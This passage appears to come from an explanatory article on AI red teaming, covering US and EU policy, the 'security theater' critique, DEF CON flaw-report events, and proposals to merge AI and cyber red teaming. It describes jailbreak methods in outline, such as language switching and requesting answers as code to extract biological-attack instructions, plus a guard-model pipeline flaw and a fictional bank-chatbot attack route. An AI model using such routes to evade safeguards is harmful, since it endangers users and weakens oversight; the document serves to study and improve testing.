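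NIST was supposed to say how to conduct the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red teaming they had done on four subjects: making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication by a model. These mostly concern what a model can do, so under the order, red teaming included capability elicitation.

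The word "any" weakened the duty, because the reporting clause required a company to disclose tests it had conducted but did not require it to conduct any. Release also did not depend on the results, so an official who received a report of a serious flaw could not have used the clause to keep the model off the market.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. On January 23 he signed another order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (text reproduced by CustomsMobile). The revocation ended the first order's definition of red teaming and its reporting requirement, but did not withdraw NIST's profile, which had always been voluntary.

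Red teaming later returned to federal policy through Executive Order 14409, under which AI developers can choose to let the government review their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that developers who take part may be questioned more closely about their red teaming results, and warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline.

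### State and European law

Some American states reward red teaming without requiring it. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a company a possible defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, including "red-team testing". Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, included a similar defense for companies that also cure the violation. This incentive is sensible because companies that fear punishment for what their testers find might avoid testing. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, instead requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to do so, but lets them choose the method.

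The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to carry out and document "adversarial testing" to identify and reduce the risks. These are the most capable models, and the law presumes that a model is one of them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

The Act does not define adversarial testing or give a reason for using the phrase. An annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing, so the legal duty covers the wider activity. A developer could fulfill it with automated attacks and no red team, and a court would not have to decide whether an exercise counted as red teaming. The phrase also avoids a clash with European financial law, where a red team test means something much more specific.

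A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way for developers to comply. Its safety and security chapter lists red teaming as an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Developers who sign the code agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. They must also decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable before releasing a model. They make the first judgment themselves, but they can no longer treat a report of serious flaws as mere information.

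## The charge of security theater, 2024 and early 2025

### Where the phrase comes from

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, coined the phrase "security theater" in 2003 for measures that reassure people without protecting them. Americans were still adding security measures in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. His blog page *Entries Tagged "security theater"* gives the example of random bag searches in subway stations, which a terrorist could avoid by walking to the next station. Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) describes the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after September 11 with no bullets in their guns.

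Schneier thought security theater was sometimes useful. His *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) describes hospital bracelets that set off an alarm if someone carries a newborn out of the maternity ward. Over 22 years, kidnappers had taken about 233 babies in the United States, or roughly one in 375,000, so the bracelets could prevent few kidnappings. But new parents worry more than that risk warrants, and a cheap device that calms them brings their fear closer to the actual risk. Schneier objected mainly to the more common kind of theater, which makes people feel safer than they are.

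A critic who calls AI red teaming security theater therefore has to show both that the testing does little to make AI systems safer and that it makes people feel safer. Most of the evidence from 2024 concerns the first claim.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, subtitled their 2024 paper "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" They searched news stories and public reports for recent exercises and chose six: Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, DeepMind's automated tests of a chatbot based on Gopher, Anthropic's studies with crowd workers and with national security specialists, and the 2023 challenge at DEF CON.

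They also searched five academic databases for "red-teaming" and "jailbreak", followed up references, and ended with 104 papers. Two of the five researchers then separately reviewed notes on every case and paper to identify the main themes.

Feffer and colleagues included jailbreak research in their search because its techniques resemble those of AI red teams, so some of the 104 papers may never have used the term "red teaming". Yet Feffer and colleagues write that researchers described all these approaches as red teaming. The survey is good evidence that people attack generative AI in many ways, but weaker evidence that they call all of them red teaming.

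Feffer and colleagues sorted the papers by type of risk. They called a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about its definition and severity, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if people agree on both in any context, as with a leak of private data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt with dissentive risks, 19 with consentive risks and 14 with both. The other two left the definitions to be worked out from scratch.

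They also sorted the papers by method:

| Method | What the testers do | Disputed risks | Agreed risks | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | People write prompts and judge the answers | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Brute force with AI | AI models write test prompts or look for bad answers | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| Algorithmic search | A program keeps changing a prompt until the model fails | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
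| Targeted attack | Testers aim at one part of the system, such as its training data or its handling of a rare language | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |

Feffer and colleagues inferred from the larger number of papers on disputed risks that the field was spending too much effort on outputs that are acceptable in some contexts. A count of papers is a rough guide to effort, and they acknowledge that the line between the two types of risk is less firm than it appears from the totals. They class material for phishing (tricking people with fake messages) as unacceptable in any situation, but a cyber red team may send such messages to a bank's staff with the bank's permission.

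The papers also differed in what they assumed an attacker can do. Some assumed, as Perez and colleagues had, that an attacker can only type prompts. Others assumed an attacker who can corrupt a model's training, or who has enough computing power to search for strings of characters that make the model stop refusing. A model that resists typed prompts may still be vulnerable to these other attacks, so Feffer and colleagues wanted researchers to state and defend their assumptions.

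The testers' times in the six exercises are hard to compare. The 30 to 50 minutes given for the crowds is one person's time on a single task, while the six to seven months given for OpenAI and Anthropic is the length of a whole project. The crowds may well have spent more hours in total. At five conversations per half hour, the 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's crowd workers would have taken about 3,900 hours, while Anthropic reported a little over 150 hours with its biosecurity experts.

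But Feffer and colleagues found that crowds with so little time per task concentrated on risks where they could easily succeed and may have left harder ones untested. The researchers thought open-ended instructions and plenty of time might produce more varied attacks, but none of the six exercises gave a crowd both.

### What happened to the findings

All six exercises uncovered harmful or risky behavior, and according to Feffer and colleagues they revealed problems that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The study therefore supports red teaming as a way to find flaws.

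It was much harder to see what developers did about the flaws. Specific examples of bad behavior were public in only three of the six cases, and only Anthropic, in its crowd worker study, released every attack. None of the organizers disclosed the full cost. Feffer and colleagues considered costs fairly safe to publish, because attackers learn little from them, and useful to outside groups deciding whether they could afford similar tests. Developers often gave no details of how they repaired publicly available models, and they had no standard way to report improvements. As a result, outsiders often could not tell whether a developer had dealt with a risk adequately.

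None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. This finding is limited evidence, because a developer that fixes what its testers find may have good reason to go ahead. Three of the exercises were also poor tests of a developer's willingness to stop, since DEF CON was a public contest and the studies by Perez and Ganguli and their colleagues were research into methods. The other three involved products, and all took place before OpenAI reportedly shelved a planned release in 2026 after internal safety tests. The finding would be more damaging if a developer had ignored a red team's recommendation to hold a model back, but Feffer and colleagues report no such case.

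The research papers offer better evidence of weak follow-through. Some researchers told OpenAI and Anthropic about vulnerabilities in their models, but most of these persisted. One exception was an attack by Nasr and others that made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work and changed its terms of use to forbid it, but only after the researchers published their paper, 90 days after first telling the company. The ban would do little to deter anyone who meant to steal data.

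Feffer and colleagues warned that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process" if companies cited it as assurance without saying what they had found or fixed. They also noted that developers mostly proposed further training as the remedy. The studies rarely or never mentioned other options, such as monitoring a model's inputs and outputs or declining to deploy it in some settings.

### What the study concluded

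Feffer and colleagues reached a narrower conclusion than their subtitle suggests. They wrote that red teaming may be a "valuable big-tent idea" for describing ways to reduce harm from generative AI, and that companies may use it effectively in private. But they said that gestures toward red teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk", based on its public definitions, "verge on security theater". This criticism does not apply to a company that red teams a model for a few named risks and claims no more than that.

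Feffer and colleagues offer little evidence that red teaming gave people false comfort. They note that Biden's executive order mentioned it eight times, and cite a survey in which 98 percent of respondents agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. But people can want a test without trusting its results blindly. Feffer and colleagues also analyzed public comments to NIST, which had asked for advice on AI red teaming. Companies, academics and nonprofits, including firms that already red teamed their own models, wanted a clearer definition and more guidance. These commenters knew they lacked a clear definition, so they, at least, do not seem to have been falsely reassured.

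The study also depends on public documents, a limitation that Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. Companies may publicize the exercises they are proudest of, which would make the six cases look better than usual practice. They may also keep their most serious tests secret to avoid helping attackers, which would make the cases look worse.

Testing can be confidential without being theater. Public documents about bank tests contain few examples of weaknesses and no repair dates, but a financial authority sees each bank's confidential report and repair plan. The nearest American equivalent for AI developers in 2024 was the reporting duty in Biden's order, which did not make a model's release depend on the results. The study makes a good case that outsiders had too little information to rely on a company's claim to have red teamed a model, but it cannot establish that the testing was only for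 show.

To make future exercises easier to judge, Feffer and colleagues wrote a bank of questions for organizers:

1. Before the exercise, they ask which version of the model the team will test, against what threat, how much risk is acceptable and what will count as success. They also ask who is on the team, and what those people might overlook.
2. During the exercise, they ask what instructions, time, computing power, access and tools the testers have, and whether these resources match the adversary's.
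3. After it, they ask who will see the reports, what the exercise cost, whether it met the earlier criteria, who will make the repairs and how anyone will check that they work.

The question about acceptable risk could do the most to prevent security theater, because a developer that publishes a limit before the test cannot quietly change it after seeing the results. The question bank is only a starting point. An organizer could answer every question and still run a weak exercise, and Feffer and colleagues left the bank's evaluation to later research.

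### Flaw reports at DEF CON 2024

In August 2024, the AI Village held a second Generative Red Team event at DEF CON, with stricter rules. In 2023 participants had looked for single examples of bad behavior. This time they had to write reports about flaws in a model, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*. Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) explains that one reason for the change is that the reports AI companies receive often describe problems that don't scale, such as a hard-to-guess series of questions that tricks a model into sharing data it shouldn't.

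The target was OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests and answers. The organizers gave participants OLMo's model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. According to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, they defined a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's "defined intent and scope".

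This changed what participants had to prove. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET research fellow who took part, quotes a claim on the card that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups (CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*). One offensive answer would not disprove that claim, so a participant had to test many prompts and show that the model failed on more than 5 percent of them.

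*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), written by some of the event's organizers and judges, describes how people judged the reports. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports to a panel of staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organization. The judges asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the model card. They compared the work to peer review and sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown only one example of a known kind of failure. Automatic scoring tools caused more confusion than they resolved. CSET (2024) likewise concluded from the event that deciding what counts as a harm or failure still takes human judgment.

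During the event, the judges introduced $50 payments for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated by the demand for more evidence, and again when the payments for jailbreaks stopped. After several discussions with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350. His progress is better evidence than the 2023 attendance figures that such events teach people to evaluate models. McGregor and colleagues put the total payout at $7,400, while DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives $7,850, shared among 48 people.

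Shea-Blymyer also began with a jailbreak. He got the model to give instructions for a biological attack by switching between languages and asking for the answer as a computer program. He later realized that he should be attacking the model card instead of the model. The card claimed broad abilities and did not say whether the model was suitable for legal advice. He made up a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" and asked the model to summarize it. The model summarized it and included a bill number. His first report had eight prompts, but the judges wanted 20. He added the rest and won the prize for best single submission.

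The Allen Institute revised the card during the event to disclaim legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two incidents in which lawyers submitted court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. They offer no evidence for this, and a lawyer who does not read the card can still get a summary of an imaginary bill. The revision made the developer's claims more accurate, which matters if the complaint is false reassurance. It did not change the model, though McGregor and colleagues expected the reports to improve later versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

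The reports also revealed a fault in how the event's system connected its two models. Instead of blocking the answer when WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, and OLMo could still comply. The judges had expected a stricter setting, and participants could not see which setting was in use. Some successful jailbreaks therefore depended as much on this connection as on the models themselves, so testing either model alone would have missed the fault.

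Some of the event's judges worked for the organization that had built the model, so they had an interest in the verdict. To offset this, volunteers helped participants argue their cases, and the system logged every prompt so that participants could not report only the failures. On the second day, the organizers required submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. This kept the work manageable, but it would have excluded an attack like the Khmer one that worked immediately in Singapore's later challenge.

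### The *Hackers' Almanack*

The harshest criticism came from DEF CON itself. In early 2025, DEF CON Franklin, a joint project of the convention and the University of Chicago, put its account of the 2024 event under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". In the milder text that followed, the project wrote that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". It recommended that designers first decide what an AI system should and should not do, then test it against those decisions, including with red team attacks. Like Feffer and colleagues, it mainly objected to relying on red teaming alone.

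Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village and ran both events, wrote the chapter's main argument. He believes that the public cannot properly red team an AI model while the documents describing its purpose are fragmented and inadequate. He writes that ordinary evaluations look for known problems, while red teaming should look for unknown ones. In practice, though, red teaming an AI model means running a set of evaluations and reporting the results. Even the largest companies cannot afford tests that cover every use of a model.

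Cattell's remedy comes from software security, where companies run disclosure programs that let outsiders report weaknesses, sometimes for a reward. He wants AI developers to adapt these programs and to accept reports of errors in their evaluations as well as their models. Since generative AI will always have weaknesses, the aim would be to make any successful attack "expensive and short lived". A report would explain the attack and give statistical proof that it works too easily.

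He was blunter about the term in the abstract of a 2024 talk, which the security newsletter tl;dr sec reproduces. Some newcomers who called themselves AI red teamers, he wrote, were protecting a brand by making it harder for a model to say bad things, and others were testing for bias. He argued that neither was really red teaming, because there was no adversary. He said he had abused the term too, as organizer of the "misnamed" event in 2023. If red teaming requires an adversary, the devil's advocates whom the Defense Science Board counted as red teams in 2003 would not qualify either.

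The almanac's introduction says that hackers enjoy shocking language but expect people to back it up with "demonstrable facts". The chapter on AI offers few. It gives no figures on whether systems that have been through red teaming are safer than others, so it does not show that the exercises fail to improve security. Cattell is more convincing about what a red team needs to be useful. The judges in 2024 could tell a flaw from an expected error only because someone had written down what OLMo was supposed to do.

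In March 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* took up the idea of statistical proof, recommending that a report about a model's bad outputs state how often relevant prompts produce them. This would help developers decide which flaws to fix first and recognize flaws that carry over to other models.

### The CSET workshop

CSET's workshop in December 2024 brought together people from universities, government and companies. Its summary, published in early 2025, sorts the problems of red teaming into measurement, scope, transparency and incentives.

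If red teaming only tries to measure security, as CSET held, a red team that finds serious flaws has done its job even if the developer ignores them, and any theater is in how the developer presents the result. CSET also wanted ways to compare exercises. One suggestion was edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. Researchers could use it to compare the prompts that defeat the safeguards on two versions of a model. It could mislead them about effort, though, because translating a question into Khmer changes every letter but takes software only seconds.

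On scope, CSET gives the example of a hacker who uses a language model to attack a company. How much the model helps depends on the hacker's skill, how he uses the model, and the company's network. Red teaming the model alone might cover the first two but not the network. CSET suggests testing whole systems where possible, repeating tests as models change, and releasing a model to a small group first to learn how people use it.

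CSET also suggests restricting a model to a list of permitted uses, so that testers only have to find where that boundary fails. Developers usually advertise a model as suitable for almost anything and then rule out uses that prove unsafe, as the Allen Institute did with legal advice. McGregor and colleagues had considered a list of permitted uses after the 2024 event, and thought a mixture of the two approaches was probably best.

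Workshop participants from every background wanted more transparency. CSET accepts that companies have reasons for secrecy, including protecting trade secrets and not helping attackers, but it asks them to disclose enough for outsiders to assess an exercise. It also asks for a body such as NIST to collect good practices for common kinds of tests.

The hardest problem is giving companies a reason to do any of this. CSET considers making developers liable for harm their models cause, which should encourage careful testing. But the harm is difficult to quantify, and a liable company would still not have to reveal how it tests. Liability could also discourage a company from looking for flaws, since a written record of a known flaw might help someone suing it. CSET thinks narrower rules, such as laws to protect children, might be easier to pass.

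### What a clean test can prove

Simple arithmetic shows how much room a clean result leaves for failures that the testers missed. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 prompts, each drawn independently and at random from a large collection, and none produces a failure. If *p* is the chance that a random prompt produces a failure, the chance of a clean test is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

When *p* is 0.3 percent, this comes to 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so a model that fails three times in every thousand prompts would still pass about one such test in 20. The clean result rules out failure rates above about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but this test cannot show that.

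Now suppose an attacker gets 1,000 independent tries against a model that fails 0.3 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Keeping that chance to 5 percent would require a failure rate of about 0.005 percent. To rule out a higher rate with the same confidence, testers would need to run about 58,000 prompts without a failure.

Real attacks fit these assumptions badly, because attackers choose their prompts and learn from each refusal. Suppose one prompt in a million always works. A random test of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1 percent chance of including it, so the model would almost certainly pass. An attacker who found that prompt on an internet forum would succeed on the first try, so a figure of 95 percent for 1,000 tries would understate the danger.

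It can also overstate the danger. If a filter blocks every question about a certain poison, an attacker who rewords one 1,000 times has in effect tried once. A developer may also notice hundreds of suspicious requests and close the account before the thousandth. Closing accounts is one way to make an attack expensive, as Cattell wanted.

If the judge misses half of the failures, the same test with no recorded failures rules out only failure rates above about 0.6 percent. A failure in the test also may not lead to real harm, since a person who gets a recipe for a weapon still has to build a working one.

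*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to use a small test to forecast failures across many more prompts. Researchers estimate the probability that each prompt will produce a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The paper found that these top probabilities rise in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows, so a test with 1,000 prompts can support a forecast for 100,000. The forecasts can still be wrong, partly because they may depend on which prompts the testers chose, and testers may not think of the ones attackers would use.

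## Two proposed remedies, 2025: return to cyber practice or widen the inquiry

Critics of AI red teaming largely agreed that its scope was unclear and its findings often led to no action, but disagreed about the remedy. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) proposed treating AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming, with realistic attackers and agreed rules. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta) called for spending less effort on finding flaws in models and more on questioning the whole system, starting before anyone builds it.

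### The case for joining cyber red teams

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* has seven authors, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, including several at its Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center. Three of them, Sinha, Feffer and Heidari, had also worked on the 2024 study of whether AI red teaming was security theater.

Sinha and colleagues argue that a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, is not imitating a real attacker. A chatbot or a self-driving car consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker looks for the weakest point in either the models or the software. They add that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and that careful design can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Testing one part can therefore make the whole system look more or less secure than it is.

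Sinha and colleagues expect both AI and cyber red teams to gain from a merger. AI red teams know how models fail, while cyber red teams have decades of practice in planning attacks and reporting what they find. Cyber red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, and Sinha and colleagues expect them to do the same for AI. They argue that extending existing institutions would be easier, faster and cheaper than building new ones.

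### A comparison of 168 papers

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* takes much of its evidence from *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, a literature review that the Software Engineering Institute published in 2025. The two papers are not independent, because six of the review's seven authors co-wrote both. The review covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, and Sinha and colleagues compare which stages of a test the papers in each group described.

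None of the 99 AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the testers and the organization agree on goals, targets and rules. Nor did any report scanning for machines and services that an attacker could reach, vulnerability analysis (working out which weaknesses are worth attacking), or exploiting a flaw in ordinary software. All of them described an attack on an AI component, which none of the 69 cyber papers did.

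These figures are good evidence that the two groups publish separately, but weaker evidence that AI red teams skip the planning, because a paper can leave out much of what a team did. A university researcher who tries a new jailbreak on a public chatbot may also have no client to agree on rules with and no network to scan, so the comparison may partly reflect a difference between research on attack methods and accounts of professional engagements. Sorting the papers into two groups could also have affected the result, if reviewers were likely to class any paper about attacking a model as AI red teaming.

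Some companies do describe planning their red teaming. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* says that a standard scheme for describing threats guides its testers' operations, and Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts in 2023 began with threat models. Both companies were describing their own work, and two large developers may not be typical.

*Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organizations that develop generative AI, notes that research on methods has concentrated on the models and has not fully examined how testers, subject experts, users and automated tools work together in a workplace. Comparing test plans, contracts and confidential reports from the two fields would be a better check on practice than comparing papers. The literature review supports the narrower conclusion that someone who learned AI red teaming from these papers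 would find many ways to attack a model but little help in planning a whole engagement.

CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* had already noted the gap in October 2023. It reported that some experts saw attacking a model with prompts as more like stress testing software than cyber red teaming. It also pointed out that a definition built around prompts leaves out AI systems that do not take written instructions.

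### Threat models, shared duties and tools

Sinha and colleagues want every AI red team to write down a threat model and keep to it. The team would use intelligence about real attacks and records of how people use the system to describe likely attackers, and would update these descriptions often. It would then choose what to attack based on how much damage a weakness could cause and how likely someone would be to exploit it.

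This would address a criticism that Sinha and colleagues repeat, that jailbreak researchers chase small gains in attack success rate without asking whether an attacker could find the same material with a web search. A team that has to state what its attacker wants is more likely to notice when a search would be enough. Sinha and colleagues also allow speculative attackers, especially in research, so testers would not have to wait for a criminal to try an attack before testing it.

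They divide responsibility for a test between the red team and its host, the organization that owns the system:

| Subject | Host's duties | Red team's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Set the scope, the threats that matter most and the results it wants | Advise from experience, put the host's goals first and follow the rules |
| Legal protection | Protect people who test in good faith | Act in good faith and stay within the limits |
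| Publication | Set a disclosure policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report weaknesses according to the policy |
| Warning others | Decide who will coordinate with other affected parties, and keep the team informed | Do the coordinating if responsible for it, or consider asking about progress |

According to Sinha and colleagues, the usage policies of leading AI companies often fail to protect outsiders who test models in good faith. A researcher who breaks a chatbot's rules to report a flaw may therefore face legal risk. Sinha and colleagues also criticize researchers for often failing to follow standard disclosure practice.

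Finally, Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to publish their tools, make them work with existing cyber tools, and build in logging and safety controls. Cyber red teams share large collections of tools, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, and use them to find easy weaknesses before spending time on hard ones. AI red teams mostly have research code that often isn't regularly maintained and doesn't cover the software around the model.

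Even with better tools, a team could get misleading results. CSET examined 23 AI red teaming tools and related resources, 18 of which could run tests on a model directly. Over half of the 18 used an AI model to score the answers. None explicitly supported human scoring, and CSET found no tool documentation that discussed how reliable the scores were. CSET also points out that every tool has a built-in threat model. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, focuses on prompt injection, so a team that uses it only because it is convenient lets the tool's developers decide which attack to test.

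### Reporting a flaw that many products share

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is an established way to report flaws in ordinary software. The person who finds a flaw tells the supplier privately, and the two agree on a deadline for fixing it. A coordinator may warn other suppliers that use the same code. The finder publishes the details once the flaw is fixed or the deadline passes. Secrecy lets the supplier protect its users before criminals learn of the flaw, and the deadline gives it a reason to act quickly.

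AI developers have a similar problem, because many products run on the same few models and different models can share a weakness. Sinha and colleagues point out that after OpenAI dealt with the attack by Nasr and others on ChatGPT's training data, Google released models with the same weakness. They suggest that better coordination might have prevented this. But the attack was probably public by then, since Feffer and colleagues say OpenAI acted only after publication. A coordinator could have made sure the right people at Google knew about the attack, but could not have forced them to act.

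OpenAI only made the attack on ChatGPT less likely to work, although Sinha and colleagues call the flaw patched. Often a developer can do no more than reduce an attack's chance of success. For example, researchers have worked for over a decade on the altered pictures that fool image classifiers, with little progress toward a fix.

Ordinary computing has flaws that cannot be fixed too. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of weaknesses in the design of modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system for directing internet traffic that is too widely used to replace. Engineers block the known attacks where they can, make others harder to carry out and add layers of defense. For AI, Sinha and colleagues recommend recording a general weakness, such as prompt injection, separately from each attack that uses it. A developer could then report stopping one attack without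 implying that it had fixed the weakness.

They expect some AI flaws to need longer deadlines and involve more parties, especially flaws in open models, which anyone can download and no developer can recall. A longer deadline means people use the product for longer without knowing about the flaw, so it is justified only if the developer uses the extra time.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also recommends coordinated disclosure, based on a design by Shayne Longpre and others. Disclosure centers would tag each report, and organizations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for example, and a government agency to reports about effects on cybersecurity. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the Software Engineering Institute has since helped develop FLARE-AI,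 an open-source platform where users can report AI flaws and developers, vendors and government agencies can coordinate their responses. Such a platform makes it easier to get a report to everyone who needs it, but someone at each company still has to read it and decide what to do.

### Objections to the merger

Sinha and colleagues briefly describe the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from ordinary software and needs separate disclosure centers and reward programs. Some who hold this view fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. For that argument, Sinha and colleagues cite an article by a marketing manager at TrojAI, an AI security company. Peterson's *AI Red Teaming: Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* (2025) stresses that models can behave unpredictably and that the risks are hard to detect with standard tests.

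Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because attackers take the easiest path, whether it runs through a model or ordinary software. This goes too far, since their own paper also describes AI failures that appear only in rare situations, models whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and weaknesses with no known fix. These differences are real, even though ordinary software sometimes has the same problems. They argue more convincingly that one attack can pass through both the model and the software around it. Separate teams could each see part of that attack and miss how the parts connect, whereas a joint team can include specialists in both.

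Bajema (2024) raised a different objection in *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI*, arguing that the most advanced models need a range of strategies, "not just a tool recycled from cybersecurity". Making the imitation attacker more realistic does not address this objection, because even an excellent red team may be unsuited to finding some kinds of harm.

### One chatbot, two tests

Suppose a bank puts a customer service chatbot on its website. It answers general questions, gives logged-in customers information about their own accounts, and passes difficult cases to staff.

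The bank first tests its chatbot with a list of 2,000 harmful prompts. Some ask for insults, others for help with crimes or for investment advice that the bank has forbidden the chatbot to give. A program sends each prompt in a new conversation, and an AI model scores the answers. The chatbot fails on 30 prompts, an attack success rate of 1.5 percent. The bank learns which subjects need better safeguards, and it can easily rerun the list after every update to see whether the rate has changed.

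But the program was not connected to any customer's account, so the chatbot had no private data to reveal. Each conversation had only one question, so the bank did not learn what happens when someone works up to a request gradually. CSET warns that tools with fixed lists can miss this kind of behavior. The scoring model also checked for offensive or forbidden text, so an answer that politely gave out a stranger's address might have passed.

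The bank then hires a red team to imitate a fraudster. In the threat model, a criminal has bought a list of customers' names and birth dates and has several weeks. He wants to see customers' recent transactions so that he can telephone them and pretend to be from the bank. The bank creates imaginary customers and makes the transactions of one of them the flag. The testers may not touch real accounts, and a manager can stop the test at any time.

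The testers start by finding out what data the chatbot can reach and which employees rely on what it writes. The chatbot refuses every request for another customer's data. But when it passes a case to staff, the system adds a summary, and a software fault marks every customer as identified, even those who never logged in. Employees trust the mark, so the testers get the imaginary customer's transactions from a helpful employee without jailbreaking the chatbot.

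Testing the model alone would have shown only that it refused correctly. A cyber red team that treated the chatbot as an ordinary web page might also have missed the fault. Programmers can fix it without retraining the model by making the summary take the customer's status from the login system. The testers can then try the same route again. The bank also learns whether its fraud department noticed anything.

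The red team had no reason to check whether the chatbot insults people, since an insult would not help the fraudster. After finding one good route to the data, it may not have looked for others that a dishonest employee with more access might use.

Both tests would probably miss a chatbot that gives an honest customer the wrong deadline for disputing a payment. The fraudster does not need to know the deadline, and a question about it would not appear on a list of harmful prompts. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false statement by its customer support chatbot. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions the case in a note about why businesses want reliable chatbots.

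### Questioning a system throughout its life

Majumdar and colleagues would have the bank start asking questions much earlier. They object that many AI companies test something they have already built, when a red team could have challenged the assumptions behind it. In their view, the team should ask what people did, or failed to do, that could make the system fail in real use. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, each with its own questions. For the bank's chatbot, these might include:

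1. Inception: does the bank need a chatbot at all, and what must it never do?
2. Design: how will it show that it is unsure, and when will it pass a customer to a person?
3. Data: which groups of customers rarely appear in the data the developer used to train it?
4. Development: could someone have tampered with a component from an outside supplier?
5. Deployment: if an update fails, will customers still be able to get some help?
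6. Maintenance: would anyone notice if the answers slowly became less accurate?
7. Retirement: what will happen to records of old conversations, including copies in backups?

They call this macro-level red teaming, and they call testing the model itself micro-level red teaming. Each should inform the other. For example, testers could use customer complaints to decide where to look, and a successful jailbreak could lead the bank to reconsider what data the chatbot can reach. Lawyers, managers and ethicists would join engineers in discussions that avoid blame, so that people will admit mistakes.

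Majumdar and colleagues also want organizations to record and rank the findings, make repairs and check that the repairs have not caused new problems. They accept that an organization need not deal with every risk, but they describe red teaming without this process as "merely a performative exercise".

If someone had asked at the design stage how the summary would establish a customer's identity, the bank's programmers might have avoided the fault. But designers can give a satisfactory answer and then build something different, and the person imitating a fraudster tests what they built.

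The main weakness of the proposal is its breadth. Majumdar and colleagues extend red teaming to server overloads, engineers' choice of training settings, and the retention of old data, which reliability engineers, auditors and privacy staff may already cover. If all of this is red teaming, a company that says it has red teamed its product tells the public even less than before. Majumdar and colleagues also report no trial of the framework on a real system and give no rule for deciding when a team has questioned enough.

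A team that works with the designers throughout a project may also come to share their assumptions. The Defense Science Board had seen military red teams lose their independence, and a collaborative team would need some protection against this, such as reporting to a senior manager outside the project.

Majumdar and colleagues say that the original purpose of red teaming was critical thinking and that cybersecurity "coopted" it as a purely adversarial exercise. But military red teams were already playing the enemy in the 1960s. The proposal more closely resembles alternative analysis, which was always only one part of red teaming.

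### Who defines harm, and who does the testing

Someone has to decide what counts as harm before anyone can test for it. Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research ask whose values AI companies use to decide this. They compare red teaming with content moderation, in which social media platforms review and remove posts. The platforms at first relied largely on their employees' instincts, under a rule summarized as "Feel bad? Take it down". Because those employees were unlike many of the platforms' users, they often underestimated harms to women and minorities.

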